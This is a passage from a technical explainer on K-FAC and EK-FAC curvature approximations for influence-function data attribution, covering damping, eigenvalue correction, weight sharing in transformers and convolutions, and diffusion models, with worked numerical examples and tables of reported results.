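$$\big(A+\pi\sqrt\lambda\,I\big)\otimes\big(S+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\sqrt\lambda\,I\big),\qquad \pi=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(A)/M}{\mathrm{tr}(S)/P}}.$$

The constant $\pi$ divides the damping between the factors according to their average eigenvalues. Multiplying out the brackets gives $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ plus two unwanted terms, which can be large. In the example with four weights, $\pi$ is 1, and at $\lambda=0.1$ the K-FAC curvatures of 1, 4, 0.25 and 1 become 1.89, 5.36, 0.67 and 1.89. Ordinary damping would give 1.1, 4.1, 0.35 and 1.1. In training, factored damping often worked better than ordinary damping, for reasons that Martens and Grosse call "somewhat mysterious". In attribution, the definition of the PBRF includes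 $\lambda$, so factored damping changes the quantity that the scores estimate. Working with the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ and adding $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue of $A\otimes S$ avoids this.

### Training and attribution

An optimizer uses K-FAC thousands of times on weights that keep changing, so each estimate must be quick to compute and is therefore rough. Martens and Grosse keep running averages of $A$ and $S$, in which the weight given to each new mini-batch (a small random sample of the data) settles at 5 per cent. They update these averages from one eighth of the mini-batch, with one sampled label per input, and recompute the inverses only every 20 steps. The factors are always slightly out of date, but the curvature changes slowly enough that this makes the updates only modestly worse.

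Training also has ways of containing the errors. Before taking a step $\Delta$, Martens and Grosse multiply it by

$$\alpha=\frac{-\nabla\bar L^\top\Delta}{\Delta^\top(F+\lambda I)\Delta},$$

which uses the exact Fisher on part of the mini-batch and requires only matrix-vector products. This corrects the length of the step, though not its direction. Without it, the raw K-FAC step failed to reduce the loss at all in their test unless they made the damping very strong. And after every step the optimizer computes a new gradient at the new position, so a poor step mostly wastes time. On three standard autoencoder problems, K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per step than well-tuned gradient descent with momentum, and much more per second, provided that it used momentum too.

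Attribution needs the curvature only at the final weights, so the factors cannot go out of date. One can average them over any amount of data, because $A$ and $S$ stay the same size however many examples go into them. Inverting them takes $M^3+P^3$ operations, so Martens and Grosse had to limit how often they did it during training. Attribution computes the inverses once and reuses them for all later queries.

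But an influence score has no later step to correct it. The inverse-curvature product goes directly into the dot product with each training gradient, so any bias in the factors affects the score. More data removes only sampling noise, not this bias. In the example with four weights, the averages over both cases were exact, yet K-FAC still assigned a curvature of 4 to a weight that has none. A faster optimizer is therefore only indirect evidence that K-FAC gives accurate influence scores. Part of the bias arises because K-FAC builds all $MP$ eigenvalues of a layer from just $M+P$ numbers, a restriction that eigenvalue correction removes.

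## How EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues

Write the eigendecompositions of K-FAC's two factors as $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$. The columns $u_1,\dots,u_M$ of $Q_A$ are patterns of input activation, with eigenvalues $\alpha_i$, and the columns $v_1,\dots,v_P$ of $Q_S$ are patterns of pseudo-gradient, with eigenvalues $\sigma_j$. The eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ are the $MP$ combinations $u_i\otimes v_j$, which together form the Kronecker eigenbasis:

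$$A\otimes S=(Q_A\otimes Q_S)(\Lambda_A\otimes\Lambda_S)(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top.$$

Moving the weights along $u_i\otimes v_j$ shifts the layer's pre-activations along $v_j$ when the input contains the pattern $u_i$. K-FAC estimates the curvature in this direction as $\alpha_i\sigma_j$, so the ratio between the curvatures for two input patterns is the same for every output pattern. For example, if $\alpha_1$ is ten times $\alpha_2$, the estimated curvature is ten times higher for $u_1$ than for $u_2$, whichever $v_j$ they are paired with.

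The true curvature along a direction is the mean squared component of the pseudo-gradient in that direction. For a pseudo-gradient $a\otimes g$ the component is $(u_i^\top a)(v_j^\top g)$, so the true value and K-FAC's value are

$$\Lambda_{ji}=\mathbb E\big[(u_i^\top a)^2(v_j^\top g)^2\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_i\sigma_j=\mathbb E\big[(u_i^\top a)^2\big]\,\mathbb E\big[(v_j^\top g)^2\big].$$

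George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors and measuring the eigenvalue $\Lambda_{ji}$ along each one. The correction to each eigenvalue equals the covariance between the squared projection of the layer's input onto $u_i$ and the squared projection of the output gradient onto $v_j$. It is positive when the model tends to be more sensitive along $v_j$ on inputs that contain a lot of pattern $u_i$, and negative when it tends to be less sensitive on them. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million eigenvalues to measure.

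One can also see EK-FAC as a diagonal method in better coordinates. Ordinary diagonal methods measure the curvature correctly, but along individual weights, which may be far from the true eigenvectors. K-FAC probably uses better directions but assigns the wrong curvature to them. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along them.

### Fitting and applying the approximation

For attribution, the weights are fixed and the procedure has four steps:

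1. Fit $A$ and $S$ for every layer on a sample of training inputs, with sampled labels, exactly as in K-FAC.
2. Compute the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. This takes on the order of $M^3+P^3$ operations per layer. The eigenvalues of the two factors are no longer needed.
3. Go through the data again with sampled labels. Rotate each pseudo-gradient into the eigenbasis, square every entry and average the results. This gives the $P\times M$ matrix $\Lambda=\mathbb E\big[(Q_S^\top\,ga^\top Q_A)^{2}\big]$, where the square applies to each entry.
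4. To multiply a gradient $V$ by the damped inverse, rotate it into the eigenbasis, divide each entry by its own curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotate it back:

$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top.$$

The third step needs its own pass over the data because the directions are unknown until $A$ and $S$ are complete. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, reports that moving from K-FAC to EK-FAC requires one extra pass. In a fully connected layer, this pass takes fairly little computation per example. The rotated pseudo-gradient is the outer product of $Q_S^\top g$ and $Q_A^\top a$, so its squared entries can be computed by squaring the entries of these two vectors and taking the outer product of the results.

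EK-FAC has to square each example's gradient before averaging. George and colleagues also tried a shortcut that squares the average gradient of a mini-batch, which an optimizer has already computed. With sampled labels, the shortcut is correct up to a constant, giving $\Lambda/B$ in expectation for a batch of $B$ examples. The cross terms vanish because the pseudo-gradients for any fixed input average to zero over the labels. With training labels, the result also includes a term from the squared average gradient over the training set, unless training has converged.

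Only the fourth step depends on the gradient $V$. It takes four matrix multiplications per layer, the same order of work as K-FAC. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of vision-language models to training samples, estimates the curvature statistics once and reuses them for all pairs of training and test examples. The low computation per gradient matters even more for *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which multiplies the inverse by the gradients of individual training examples as well as the query gradient. LiSSA would need a separate iterative run for each gradient.

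The inverse also has a simple square root, which comes from replacing each divisor $\Lambda_{ji}+\lambda$ with its square root. If we apply this square root of the inverse to both the query gradient and the training gradient, the influence score is their dot product, apart from the sign.

### Where the transposes go

The formulas above store eigenvectors as columns, so $Q^\top$ takes a gradient into the eigenbasis and $Q$ takes it back. Grosse and colleagues define their matrices the same way, but they omit the transpose in the formula for the diagonal and swap the transposes in the final product, as if the eigenvectors were rows. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* also omits the transpose in the formula for the diagonal. A footnote in the original paper mistakenly gives the formula for $(A\otimes B)^\top\mathrm{vec}(C)$ as the one for $(A\otimes B)\,\mathrm{vec}(C)$.

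Slips like these need not reach the code, but anyone who implements the printed formulas could get wrong curvatures without noticing. Take the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, whose eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so a solver may return either of

$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

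The first matrix is symmetric, so leaving out the transpose changes nothing. With the second matrix, leaving it out swaps the two variances, so the direction with curvature 3 is assigned a variance of 1 and the direction with curvature 1 a variance of 3.

The order of the Kronecker product is also easy to get wrong. Dangel and colleagues point out that the literature flattens a weight matrix by stacking its columns, while implementations flatten it row by row, which turns $A\otimes S$ into $S\otimes A$. The matrix form in step 4 avoids the problem because it never flattens the gradient.

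### Why no other diagonal does better

George and colleagues prove that the measured diagonal is the best one for its basis. They measure error by the Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $X$. Rotating a matrix leaves this norm unchanged. Let $p=a\otimes g$ be the pseudo-gradient, $G_\ell=\mathbb E[pp^\top]$ the layer's exact block, $Q=Q_A\otimes Q_S$, and $D$ any diagonal matrix. Then

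$$\|G_\ell-QDQ^\top\|_F^2=\|Q^\top G_\ell Q-D\|_F^2=\sum_k\big((Q^\top G_\ell Q)_{kk}-D_{kk}\big)^2+\sum_{k\neq l}(Q^\top G_\ell Q)_{kl}^2.$$

The second sum does not involve $D$. The first is zero when $D_{kk}=(Q^\top G_\ell Q)_{kk}=\mathbb E[(Q^\top p)_k^2]$, which is what EK-FAC measures. K-FAC also has the form $QDQ^\top$, with $D=\Lambda_A\otimes\Lambda_S$, so its error is at least as large. The two squared errors differ by the sum of the squared differences between the two methods' eigenvalues. Both methods set the blocks between layers to zero, so EK-FAC is also at least as close as K-FAC to the curvature matrix of the whole network.

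Since a rotation does not change the trace, EK-FAC's eigenvalues also add up to the true total curvature of the layer. K-FAC's need not.

### The example with four weights, corrected

The layer in the earlier example had two equally frequent cases, $a=(2,0)$ with $g=(1,0)$, and $a=(0,1)$ with $g=(0,2)$. Both factors were diagonal, so the eigenvectors lie along the individual weights and the rotations do nothing. With rows for the outputs and columns for the inputs, K-FAC's eigenvalues and EK-FAC's are

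$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.25\\4&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first case, the squared activations are $(4,0)$ and the squared pseudo-gradients are $(1,0)$, so only the weight from input 1 to output 1 gets a nonzero contribution, which is 4. In the second case, only the weight from input 2 to output 2 does, and its contribution is also 4. Averaging over the two cases gives 2 for each of these weights and 0 for the others. With the weights in the same order as before, the result is $\mathrm{diag}(2,0,0,2)$, which is the exact curvature.

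Suppose that the query gradient and the training gradient are both $(1,1,0,0)$, and that $\lambda=0.1$. Leaving aside the minus sign in the influence formula, EK-FAC gives

$$\frac1{2+0.1}+\frac1{0+0.1}\approx10.5,$$

which is the correct value. K-FAC gives $\frac1{1.1}+\frac1{4.1}\approx1.15$, about nine times too small. Almost all of the correct value comes from the second weight, on which only a document unlike the fitting data has a gradient.

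EK-FAC is exact here because the true eigenvectors happen to belong to the Kronecker eigenbasis. In general they don't.

### What a diagonal cannot capture

Now let $a=(2,s)$ and $g=(2,s)$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. (Giving $g$ a random sign, so that it averages to zero as a pseudo-gradient should, would again leave every matrix unchanged.) The pseudo-gradient of the four weights is $(4,2s,2s,1)$, and the exact block is

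$$G_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}16&0&0&4\\0&4&4&0\\0&4&4&0\\4&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 17, 8, 0 and 0. Both factors are $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so K-FAC gives $\mathrm{diag}(16,4,4,1)$. EK-FAC gives the same matrix. The squared activations and squared pseudo-gradients never vary, so their covariance is zero and there is nothing to correct. All of the error is off the diagonal, where neither method can represent it.

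The second and third weights always have the same pseudo-gradient. Raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount therefore leaves the predictions unchanged to first order, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Both methods estimate it as 4. With $\lambda=0.1$, they divide the gradient $(0,1,-1,0)$ by 4.1 instead of 0.1, which makes the response 1/41 of the correct size. For $(0,1,1,0)$, which raises both weights, they also divide by 4.1, but the correct divisor is 8.1, so the response is about twice the correct size.

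These errors can also hide an influence completely. Suppose the query gradient is 1 on the second weight and zero elsewhere, and the training gradient is 1 on the third weight and zero elsewhere. The exact product is about $-4.9$ because the two weights can compensate for each other, but K-FAC and EK-FAC both give 0. Hong and colleagues likewise explain that eigenvalue correction rescales the coordinates but does not rotate them, so it cannot recover any coupling between them.

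How much coupling remains depends on the basis, but the optimality proof holds for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, so it doesn't show that EK-FAC's basis is a good choice. Choosing the identity gives the ordinary diagonal approximation, which EK-FAC is not guaranteed to beat. Suppose we add a third case to the first example, as frequent as each of the other two, with $a=(1,1)$ and $g=(0,0)$. It represents an input on which the model is certain of its answer. This case adds nothing to the curvature, and the exact block is $\mathrm{diag}(1.33,0,0,1.33)$. But $A$ averages over all inputs, so the third case tilts its eigenvectors away from the individual weights by about 17 degrees. The ordinary diagonal approximation is still exact, while EK-FAC's Frobenius error is 39 per cent of the block's norm.

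The Kronecker eigenbasis may well work better for real networks than for this construction. George and colleagues plotted the correlations among the gradients of 250 weights in the second layer of a small network trained on MNIST. The gradients were far less correlated in the Kronecker eigenbasis than in the original coordinates, though the plot covers only part of one layer.

### A closer matrix can give a worse inverse product

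The optimality proof applies to the approximation of $G$, but influence scores use the inverse. George and colleagues state in a footnote that a better approximation of $G$ does not guarantee a more accurate product of its inverse and a gradient. The Frobenius norm mostly reflects errors in the large entries, while inversion magnifies errors in directions of low curvature.

A small change to the example with $s$ shows the problem. If the layer is inactive on half of all inputs, with $a$ and $g$ both zero, the exact block halves, and so does EK-FAC's diagonal, to $(8,2,2,0.5)$. K-FAC halves each factor, so its eigenvalues fall to a quarter of their original values, $(4,1,1,0.25)$. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies two gradients at $\lambda=0.1$.

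| Gradient | Exact | EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1,-1,0)$ | 10 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

EK-FAC is closer to the exact matrix, but for the first gradient K-FAC comes closer to the exact product. K-FAC underestimates the curvature of both weights, and for this gradient that error partly offsets the error from ignoring their coupling. For the second gradient the two errors add up, and EK-FAC comes closer to the exact product.

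Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the correction improves influence scores on real networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that it does. In most of the small networks Hong and colleagues tested, wrong eigenvalues were the largest source of K-FAC's error.

### The original evidence from training

George and colleagues designed EK-FAC as an optimizer and tested how fast it trains networks. On an eight-layer autoencoder for MNIST, it reduced the training loss more per epoch than K-FAC. The version that squares mini-batch average gradients was also faster in elapsed time, while the version that squares individual gradients only matched K-FAC. EK-FAC also made more progress per epoch on two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-34, when both methods recomputed their computationally demanding matrices only once every 500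 steps. On VGG11, the advantage shrank with smaller batches, and K-FAC with batches of 200 matched EK-FAC in elapsed time.

Much of this advantage comes from updating the eigenvalues as the weights change. Eigendecompositions and inverses take too long to compute at every step, but an optimizer can update EK-FAC's eigenvalues with every mini-batch. In one experiment, George and colleagues computed the eigenbasis only at the start of training. K-FAC's eigenvalues for one small layer soon drifted away from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer.

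Attribution does not benefit from this, because the model's weights stay fixed. It does benefit from the correction at fixed weights, but these experiments do not isolate that effect. The experiments also used the empirical Fisher, to which the derivation applies equally. EK-FAC has nevertheless become the "de facto standard" for applying K-FAC to attribution, according to Dangel and colleagues.

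### Damping in the eigenbasis

Damped influence functions need the inverse of $G+\lambda I$. Because $QQ^\top=I$, adding $\lambda I$ to EK-FAC's matrix is the same as adding $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue:

$$Q\Lambda Q^\top+\lambda I=Q(\Lambda+\lambda I)Q^\top.$$

This step introduces no further error, and changing $\lambda$ later requires no refitting.

Plain K-FAC inverts $A$ and $S$ separately, so it relies on the factored damping of Martens and Grosse, which adds the unwanted terms $\sqrt\lambda\,(\alpha_i/\pi+\pi\sigma_j)$ to the divisor along $u_i\otimes v_j$. These terms vary with direction, and even an input pattern that never occurs ($\alpha_i=0$) gets extra damping in proportion to $\sigma_j$. In the example with four weights, factored damping lowers K-FAC's product for the gradient $(1,1,0,0)$ from 1.15 to 0.72, further from the correct value of 10.5.

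K-FAC can also compute the exact damped inverse by eigendecomposing both factors, as Martens and Grosse show in an appendix. They adopted factored damping because they saw no efficient way to combine ordinary damping with their block-tridiagonal variant, and kept it for the block-diagonal one because it worked well. Exact damping therefore comes from the eigendecomposition, not the corrected eigenvalues. However, EK-FAC cannot use factored damping, because its eigenvalues no longer split into one part for $A$ and another for $S$.

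Damping also serves a different purpose in training. Martens and Grosse could not find a value of $\lambda$ that made K-FAC's steps as good as those computed with the exact Fisher when they used ordinary damping alone. They suspected that $\lambda$ had to stay large to compensate for K-FAC's inaccuracy, and that this large $\lambda$ masked the small eigenvalues. An optimizer can adjust $\lambda$ to whatever trains fastest, but in attribution $\lambda$ is part of the definition of the PBRF.

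### How much damping to use

The effect of $\lambda$ on a score is easiest to see after rescaling the gradients. Let $\mu_k$ be the curvature along direction $k$, and write the components of the query and training gradients in that direction as $\sqrt{\mu_k}\,c_k$ and $\sqrt{\mu_k}\,c'_k$. Up to sign, the influence score is

$$\sum_k\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\lambda}\,c_k\,c'_k.$$

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) derives this form and interprets damping as a soft limit on the number of directions that matter, since only those with $\mu_k$ well above $\lambda$ have a weight close to 1. The limit depends on $c_k$ and $c'_k$ being about 1 on average. EK-FAC, unlike K-FAC, guarantees this average for pseudo-gradients in every direction of its basis, because $\Lambda$ is defined as their mean square in each direction. Even with EK-FAC, the limit fails when an unusual gradient is large in a flat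 direction, as $(1,1,0,0)$ was in the example with four weights.

Grosse and colleagues set the damping separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue:

$$\lambda_\ell=0.1\times\mathrm{mean}(\Lambda_\ell).$$

A direction with average curvature then has a weight of 0.91, one with a tenth of the average has 0.5, and one with a thousandth has 0.01. Because EK-FAC preserves the trace, the mean eigenvalue is the mean squared pseudo-gradient per weight. In the example with four weights the mean is 1, so the rule gives $\lambda=0.1$, the value used there. K-FAC's mean for the same layer is 1.56, which would give 0.156.

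The rule adapts to the scale of each layer, whereas a single $\lambda$ for the whole network might outweigh the curvature of one layer and hardly affect another. Separate values change the PBRF slightly, because its penalty on the distance from the original parameters then has a different strength for each layer. The parameters of layers with low average curvature can move more freely.

Some researchers discard small eigenvalues instead of damping them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses EK-FAC with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the eigenvalues above a threshold and ignores the directions whose eigenvalues fall below it. The default threshold is $10^{-4}$ times the layer's largest eigenvalue. The pseudo-inverse removes a gradient component in a flat direction, whereas damping multiplies it by nearly $1/\lambda$. In the example, the pseudo-inverse reduces the correct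 product for $(1,1,0,0)$ from 10.5 to 0.5. K-FAC gives 1.25 because its approximation has no flat directions in that layer, so its product is now too large instead of too small.

If the curvature matrix is exact and the model has a softmax output, the two treatments agree about exactly flat directions for any example used to compute the matrix. When a direction has zero curvature, the pseudo-gradient has no component along it for any label the model could draw. A softmax gives every label some probability, including the true one, so the training gradient has no component along it either. The two treatments disagree about nearly flat directions and about examples that were not used to compute the matrix.

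Hong and colleagues also used a pseudo-inverse, with a fixed threshold of $10^{-4}$, because they thought damping would alter the curvature of each approximation differently and make their comparison unfair. They did not test other thresholds. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) instead computes the LDS of K-FAC influence over a range of damping values, which lets readers separate the effect of damping from that of the curvature approximation.

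## Layers applied many times per example: tokens, image positions and diffusion models

The derivation of K-FAC assumes that a network uses each layer once per example, so that the layer's pseudo-gradient is a single outer product $ga^\top$. Most modern networks break this assumption by using the same weights many times per example, which is called weight sharing. A language model applies the same weight matrix to every token, and a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image.

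Suppose a layer runs at $T$ positions, with inputs $a_t$ and pre-activation pseudo-gradients $g_t$. Its pseudo-gradient is then the sum $\sum_t g_ta_t^\top$, and its block of $G$ is

$$G_\ell=\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{t'=1}^T\mathbb E\big[a_ta_{t'}^\top\otimes g_tg_{t'}^\top\big].$$

The double sum has $T$ terms that pair a position with itself and $T(T-1)$ terms that pair two different positions. K-FAC's factors contain only single-position statistics, so they miss interactions between positions.

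### From T to T squared

Grosse and colleagues work out two extreme cases. If the terms $g_ta_t^\top$ are independent across tokens, the products of terms from different tokens average to zero, and the block is $T$ times the block for a single token. If the terms are identical, every pair contributes equally, and the block is $T^2$ times the single-token block. For a sequence of 512 tokens, these factors are 512 and 262,144.

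The factor varies with direction, so rescaling by a constant can't correct for it. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from token to token, while directions related to a text's topic stay correlated over long distances. If one direction is independent across 512 tokens and another is perfectly correlated, any single factor is wrong by at least 22-fold for one of them. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel, which brings the curvature below $T$ times the single-token value.

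The size of the interactions depends on where the layer is in the network. K-FAC samples a separate label at each position, so the pseudo-gradients at two positions can be correlated only through predictions that both positions affect. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. After the last attention layer, each token affects only its own prediction, so the interactions are zero and the factor $T$ is correct. In earlier layers, the gradient from a single sampled label reaches many tokens, so their pseudo-gradients can be correlated.

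### Extra assumptions for convolutions

Convolutional networks were the first of these cases to get their own version of K-FAC. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (Grosse and Martens, 2016) uses the image classifier AlexNet as an example. Its second convolutional layer has 5-by-5 filters that connect 48 input channels to 128 output channels at 729 positions. The layer has 245,888 parameters, but its block of the Fisher matrix has about 60.5 billion entries.

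Grosse and Martens reduce such a block to one Kronecker product with three assumptions:

- Activations are independent of pseudo-gradients at all positions. Each term of the double sum then splits into an activation part and a pseudo-gradient part.
- Pseudo-gradients at different positions are uncorrelated, so every term that pairs two different positions is zero.
- The statistics do not depend on the absolute position in the image. The remaining $T$ terms therefore have the same pseudo-gradient part, which comes out of the sum as a common factor $S$.

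The result is $\big(\sum_t\mathbb E[a_ta_t^\top]\big)\otimes S$, where $a_t$ is the image patch under the filter at position $t$. For the AlexNet layer, the factors are 1,201 by 1,201 and 128 by 128.

Grosse and Martens estimate the first factor by averaging $a_ta_t^\top$ directly over the patches, with zeros beyond the image border. This avoids negative eigenvalues while still accounting for the borders. Building the factor from estimated correlations between activations at each distance can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which made training diverge. Ignoring the borders removes the negative eigenvalues but gave very inaccurate statistics, especially in higher layers, where the filters are about as large as the image.

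The assumption about absolute position is mild, since a convolution already treats all positions alike. The assumption of uncorrelated pseudo-gradients is stronger. Grosse and Martens report that it described their networks quite well, but it can fail completely. For example, if a linear network averages its outputs over all positions to make one prediction, every position receives the same pseudo-gradient.

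### The expand and reduce forms

*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) shows that the appropriate approximation depends on whether the network merges its positions before the loss is computed. The paper derives a form of K-FAC for each case. In the expand setting, which includes translation and next-token prediction, the loss has a separate term for each position. In the reduce setting, which includes image classification, the network merges the positions first, and the loss has one term per example.

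K-FAC-expand treats the positions as if they were separate examples, which Dangel and colleagues describe as flattening them into the batch. Its factors are

$$A=\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\big[a_ta_t^\top\big],\qquad S=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[g_tg_t^\top\big].$$

This form ignores all interactions between positions. For convolutions, it is the approximation of Grosse and Martens. K-FAC-reduce combines the positions before computing the factors:

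$$A=\mathbb E\big[\bar a\bar a^\top\big],\quad S=\mathbb E\big[\hat g\hat g^\top\big],\qquad \bar a=\frac1T\sum_ta_t,\quad \hat g=\sum_tg_t.$$

It includes the interactions, but replaces the sum of outer products for each example with the single outer product $\hat g\bar a^\top$.

A small example shows why the loss matters. A layer with two inputs and one output runs at two positions, where its inputs are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. The network uses squared error, either with a separate loss at each position or with one loss on the sum of the two outputs. The table gives the curvature of the two weights. (The off-diagonal entries are zero throughout.)

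| Loss | Exact | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per position | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 2, 0 |
| One on the summed output | 4, 0 | 2, 8 | 4, 0 |

When the network adds its outputs, the contributions of the second input cancel, so the second weight doesn't affect the prediction and has zero curvature. K-FAC-expand doesn't account for this cancellation, while K-FAC-reduce always assumes it, even when each position has its own loss.

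Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that K-FAC-expand and K-FAC-reduce each give the exact layer blocks for deep linear networks with squared error, in the setting each was designed for. For K-FAC-reduce, the network must also sum or average the positions with equal weights. The K-FAC-expand result fails with attention. Even in a simplified attention layer without the softmax, the prediction at one token depends on the outputs of the key and value weights at every token, so the interactions that K-FAC-expand ignores are not zero.

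Implementations also differ in how they scale K-FAC-expand. According to Eschenhagen and colleagues, earlier work on transformers leaves out the factor $1/T$ in $A$, which makes the approximate block $T$ times larger. The approximation is right for independent tokens if the factor is included, and for identical tokens if it is left out. In plain K-FAC with a fixed $\lambda$ and 512-token sequences, the choice changes the strength of damping relative to the curvature by a factor of 512. It makes no difference in EK-FAC, which keeps only the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$.

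K-FAC-reduce takes less time and memory than K-FAC-expand. For an image classifier with batches of 1,024, an optimizer step took 0.63 seconds with K-FAC-reduce and 1.36 seconds with K-FAC-expand, which ran out of memory with batches of 2,048. The two forms trained networks about equally well. On a vision transformer, K-FAC-expand took 72 per cent as many steps as the reference optimizer to reach the target accuracy, and K-FAC-reduce took 76 per cent.

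The two forms differed more when Eschenhagen and colleagues used the curvature to choose the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. K-FAC-reduce took half the time, but K-FAC-expand gave a lower test loss: 0.42 against 0.70 without data augmentation, and 0.24 against 0.35 with it. Like attribution, this task depends on the curvature values themselves, so similar training speeds are weak evidence that the two forms would give equally good influence scores.

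### EK-FAC on whole sequences

Grosse and colleagues considered it unclear whether the assumptions made for convolutions would hold in transformers. They instead rely on the eigenvalue correction. First they fit $A$ and $S$ as if all tokens were independent, and compute the eigenvectors. Then they measure the eigenvalues on the pseudo-gradients of whole sequences:

$$\Lambda=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_tQ_S^\top g_ta_t^\top Q_A\Big)^{2}\Big],$$

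where the square again applies to each entry. Because the sum comes before the square, each eigenvalue includes the interactions between tokens along its direction. A direction whose terms are independent gets a factor of $T$, and one whose terms are identical gets $T^2$, without any assumption about which is which. In the example above, this procedure gives the exact curvature for both losses.

The correction does not change the eigenvectors, which still come from single tokens. Grosse and colleagues note that EK-FAC can therefore miss large off-diagonal terms if the correlations between tokens do not line up with the eigenbasis. Suppose the inputs at the two positions are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the network has one loss on the summed output. The exact block and EK-FAC's approximation are

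$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

No single position has both inputs active, so $A$ is diagonal and does not reflect that the two weights can compensate for each other. Moving the weights along $(1,-2)$ leaves the prediction unchanged. If the query and training gradients both point in this direction and $\lambda=0.1$, the exact score is 50 in absolute value, but EK-FAC gives 3.9.

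Measuring the eigenvalues also takes more work than in a layer that runs once per example, because one has to sum each sequence's $T$ outer products before squaring, while keeping the sequences in a batch separate.

Language-model code often averages the loss over tokens, but Grosse and colleagues stress that the pseudo-gradients must come from the summed loss. Averaging divides the Gauss-Newton Hessian by $T$ but the squared pseudo-gradients by $T^2$, so the two no longer match. The code samples a label at each position only to compute the pseudo-gradient, and the model still receives the true tokens as inputs. The sampled labels therefore need not match the next input tokens. This is correct because $G$ describes the model's predictions on the actual training inputs.

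The sum over tokens has one advantage for attribution. The training gradient is also a sum, so an influence score splits into one contribution per token:

$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_t\nabla f^\top(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}r_t,$$

where $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation and $r_t$ is the part of the training gradient that arises at token $t$. Grosse and colleagues use these contributions to highlight the influential parts of a document. The highlighted token is not necessarily the one whose removal would matter most, since its activations contain information from earlier tokens and its gradient contains information from later predictions. The highlight also falls one token early. If learning to predict "George" after "President" is what matters, the highlighted token is "President". Grosse and colleagues found the signs of individual contributions hard to interpret.

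### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its network typically combines several kinds of shared layers, including convolutions, attention and ordinary linear layers. Each training step adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network predicts that noise with squared error as the loss. The loss for one image is an average over noise levels and random draws of the noise.

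The Gauss-Newton Hessian depends on which part of the loss one linearises, and *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* compares two choices. One can linearise the network's output and keep the squared error as the outer function, which gives

$$G_{\text{model}}=\mathbb E\big[J^\top(2I)J\big],$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the predicted noise and the average runs over images, noise levels and noise draws. Alternatively, one can linearise $\exp(-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the average loss for one image, with $-\log$ as the outer function. This gives the empirical Fisher $\mathbb E[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top]$, which earlier attribution methods for diffusion models used implicitly.

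The study recommends $G_{\text{model}}$ because linearising $\exp(-\ell)$ is a stronger assumption than linearising the network. The empirical Fisher also has at most one nonzero eigenvalue per training image, so with 5,000 images and 38.3 million parameters, nearly all directions would appear flat.

For a 32-by-32 colour image, the network has 3,072 output values, too many to compute $J$ explicitly, so the researchers sample targets from the model, as in a classifier. They add standard Gaussian noise to the network's own prediction to get a target, then backpropagate the squared error. The average outer product of these pseudo-gradients equals $G_{\text{model}}$ up to a constant factor. They compute $A$ from the activations and $S$ from the pseudo-gradients, averaging over images, noise levels and noise draws. They use the expand form for shared layers because the loss has a term for every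 output value, and then apply the eigenvalue correction.

They tested the scores on models trained on CIFAR-2 (5,000 small photographs), CIFAR-10 (50,000) and ArtBench (50,000 artworks). To compute the LDS, they retrained each model on random halves of its training set and recorded the diffusion loss on generated images. The table gives each method's LDS with its best damping value and, in brackets, with a default value.

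| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| TRAK | 0.103 (0.013) | 0.089 (0.052) | 0.098 (0.075) |
| D-TRAK | 0.209 (0.001) | 0.154 (0.009) | 0.138 (0.010) |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.267 (0.262) | 0.226 (0.204) | 0.169 (0.160) |
| One retrained model | 0.503 | 0.412 | 0.213 |

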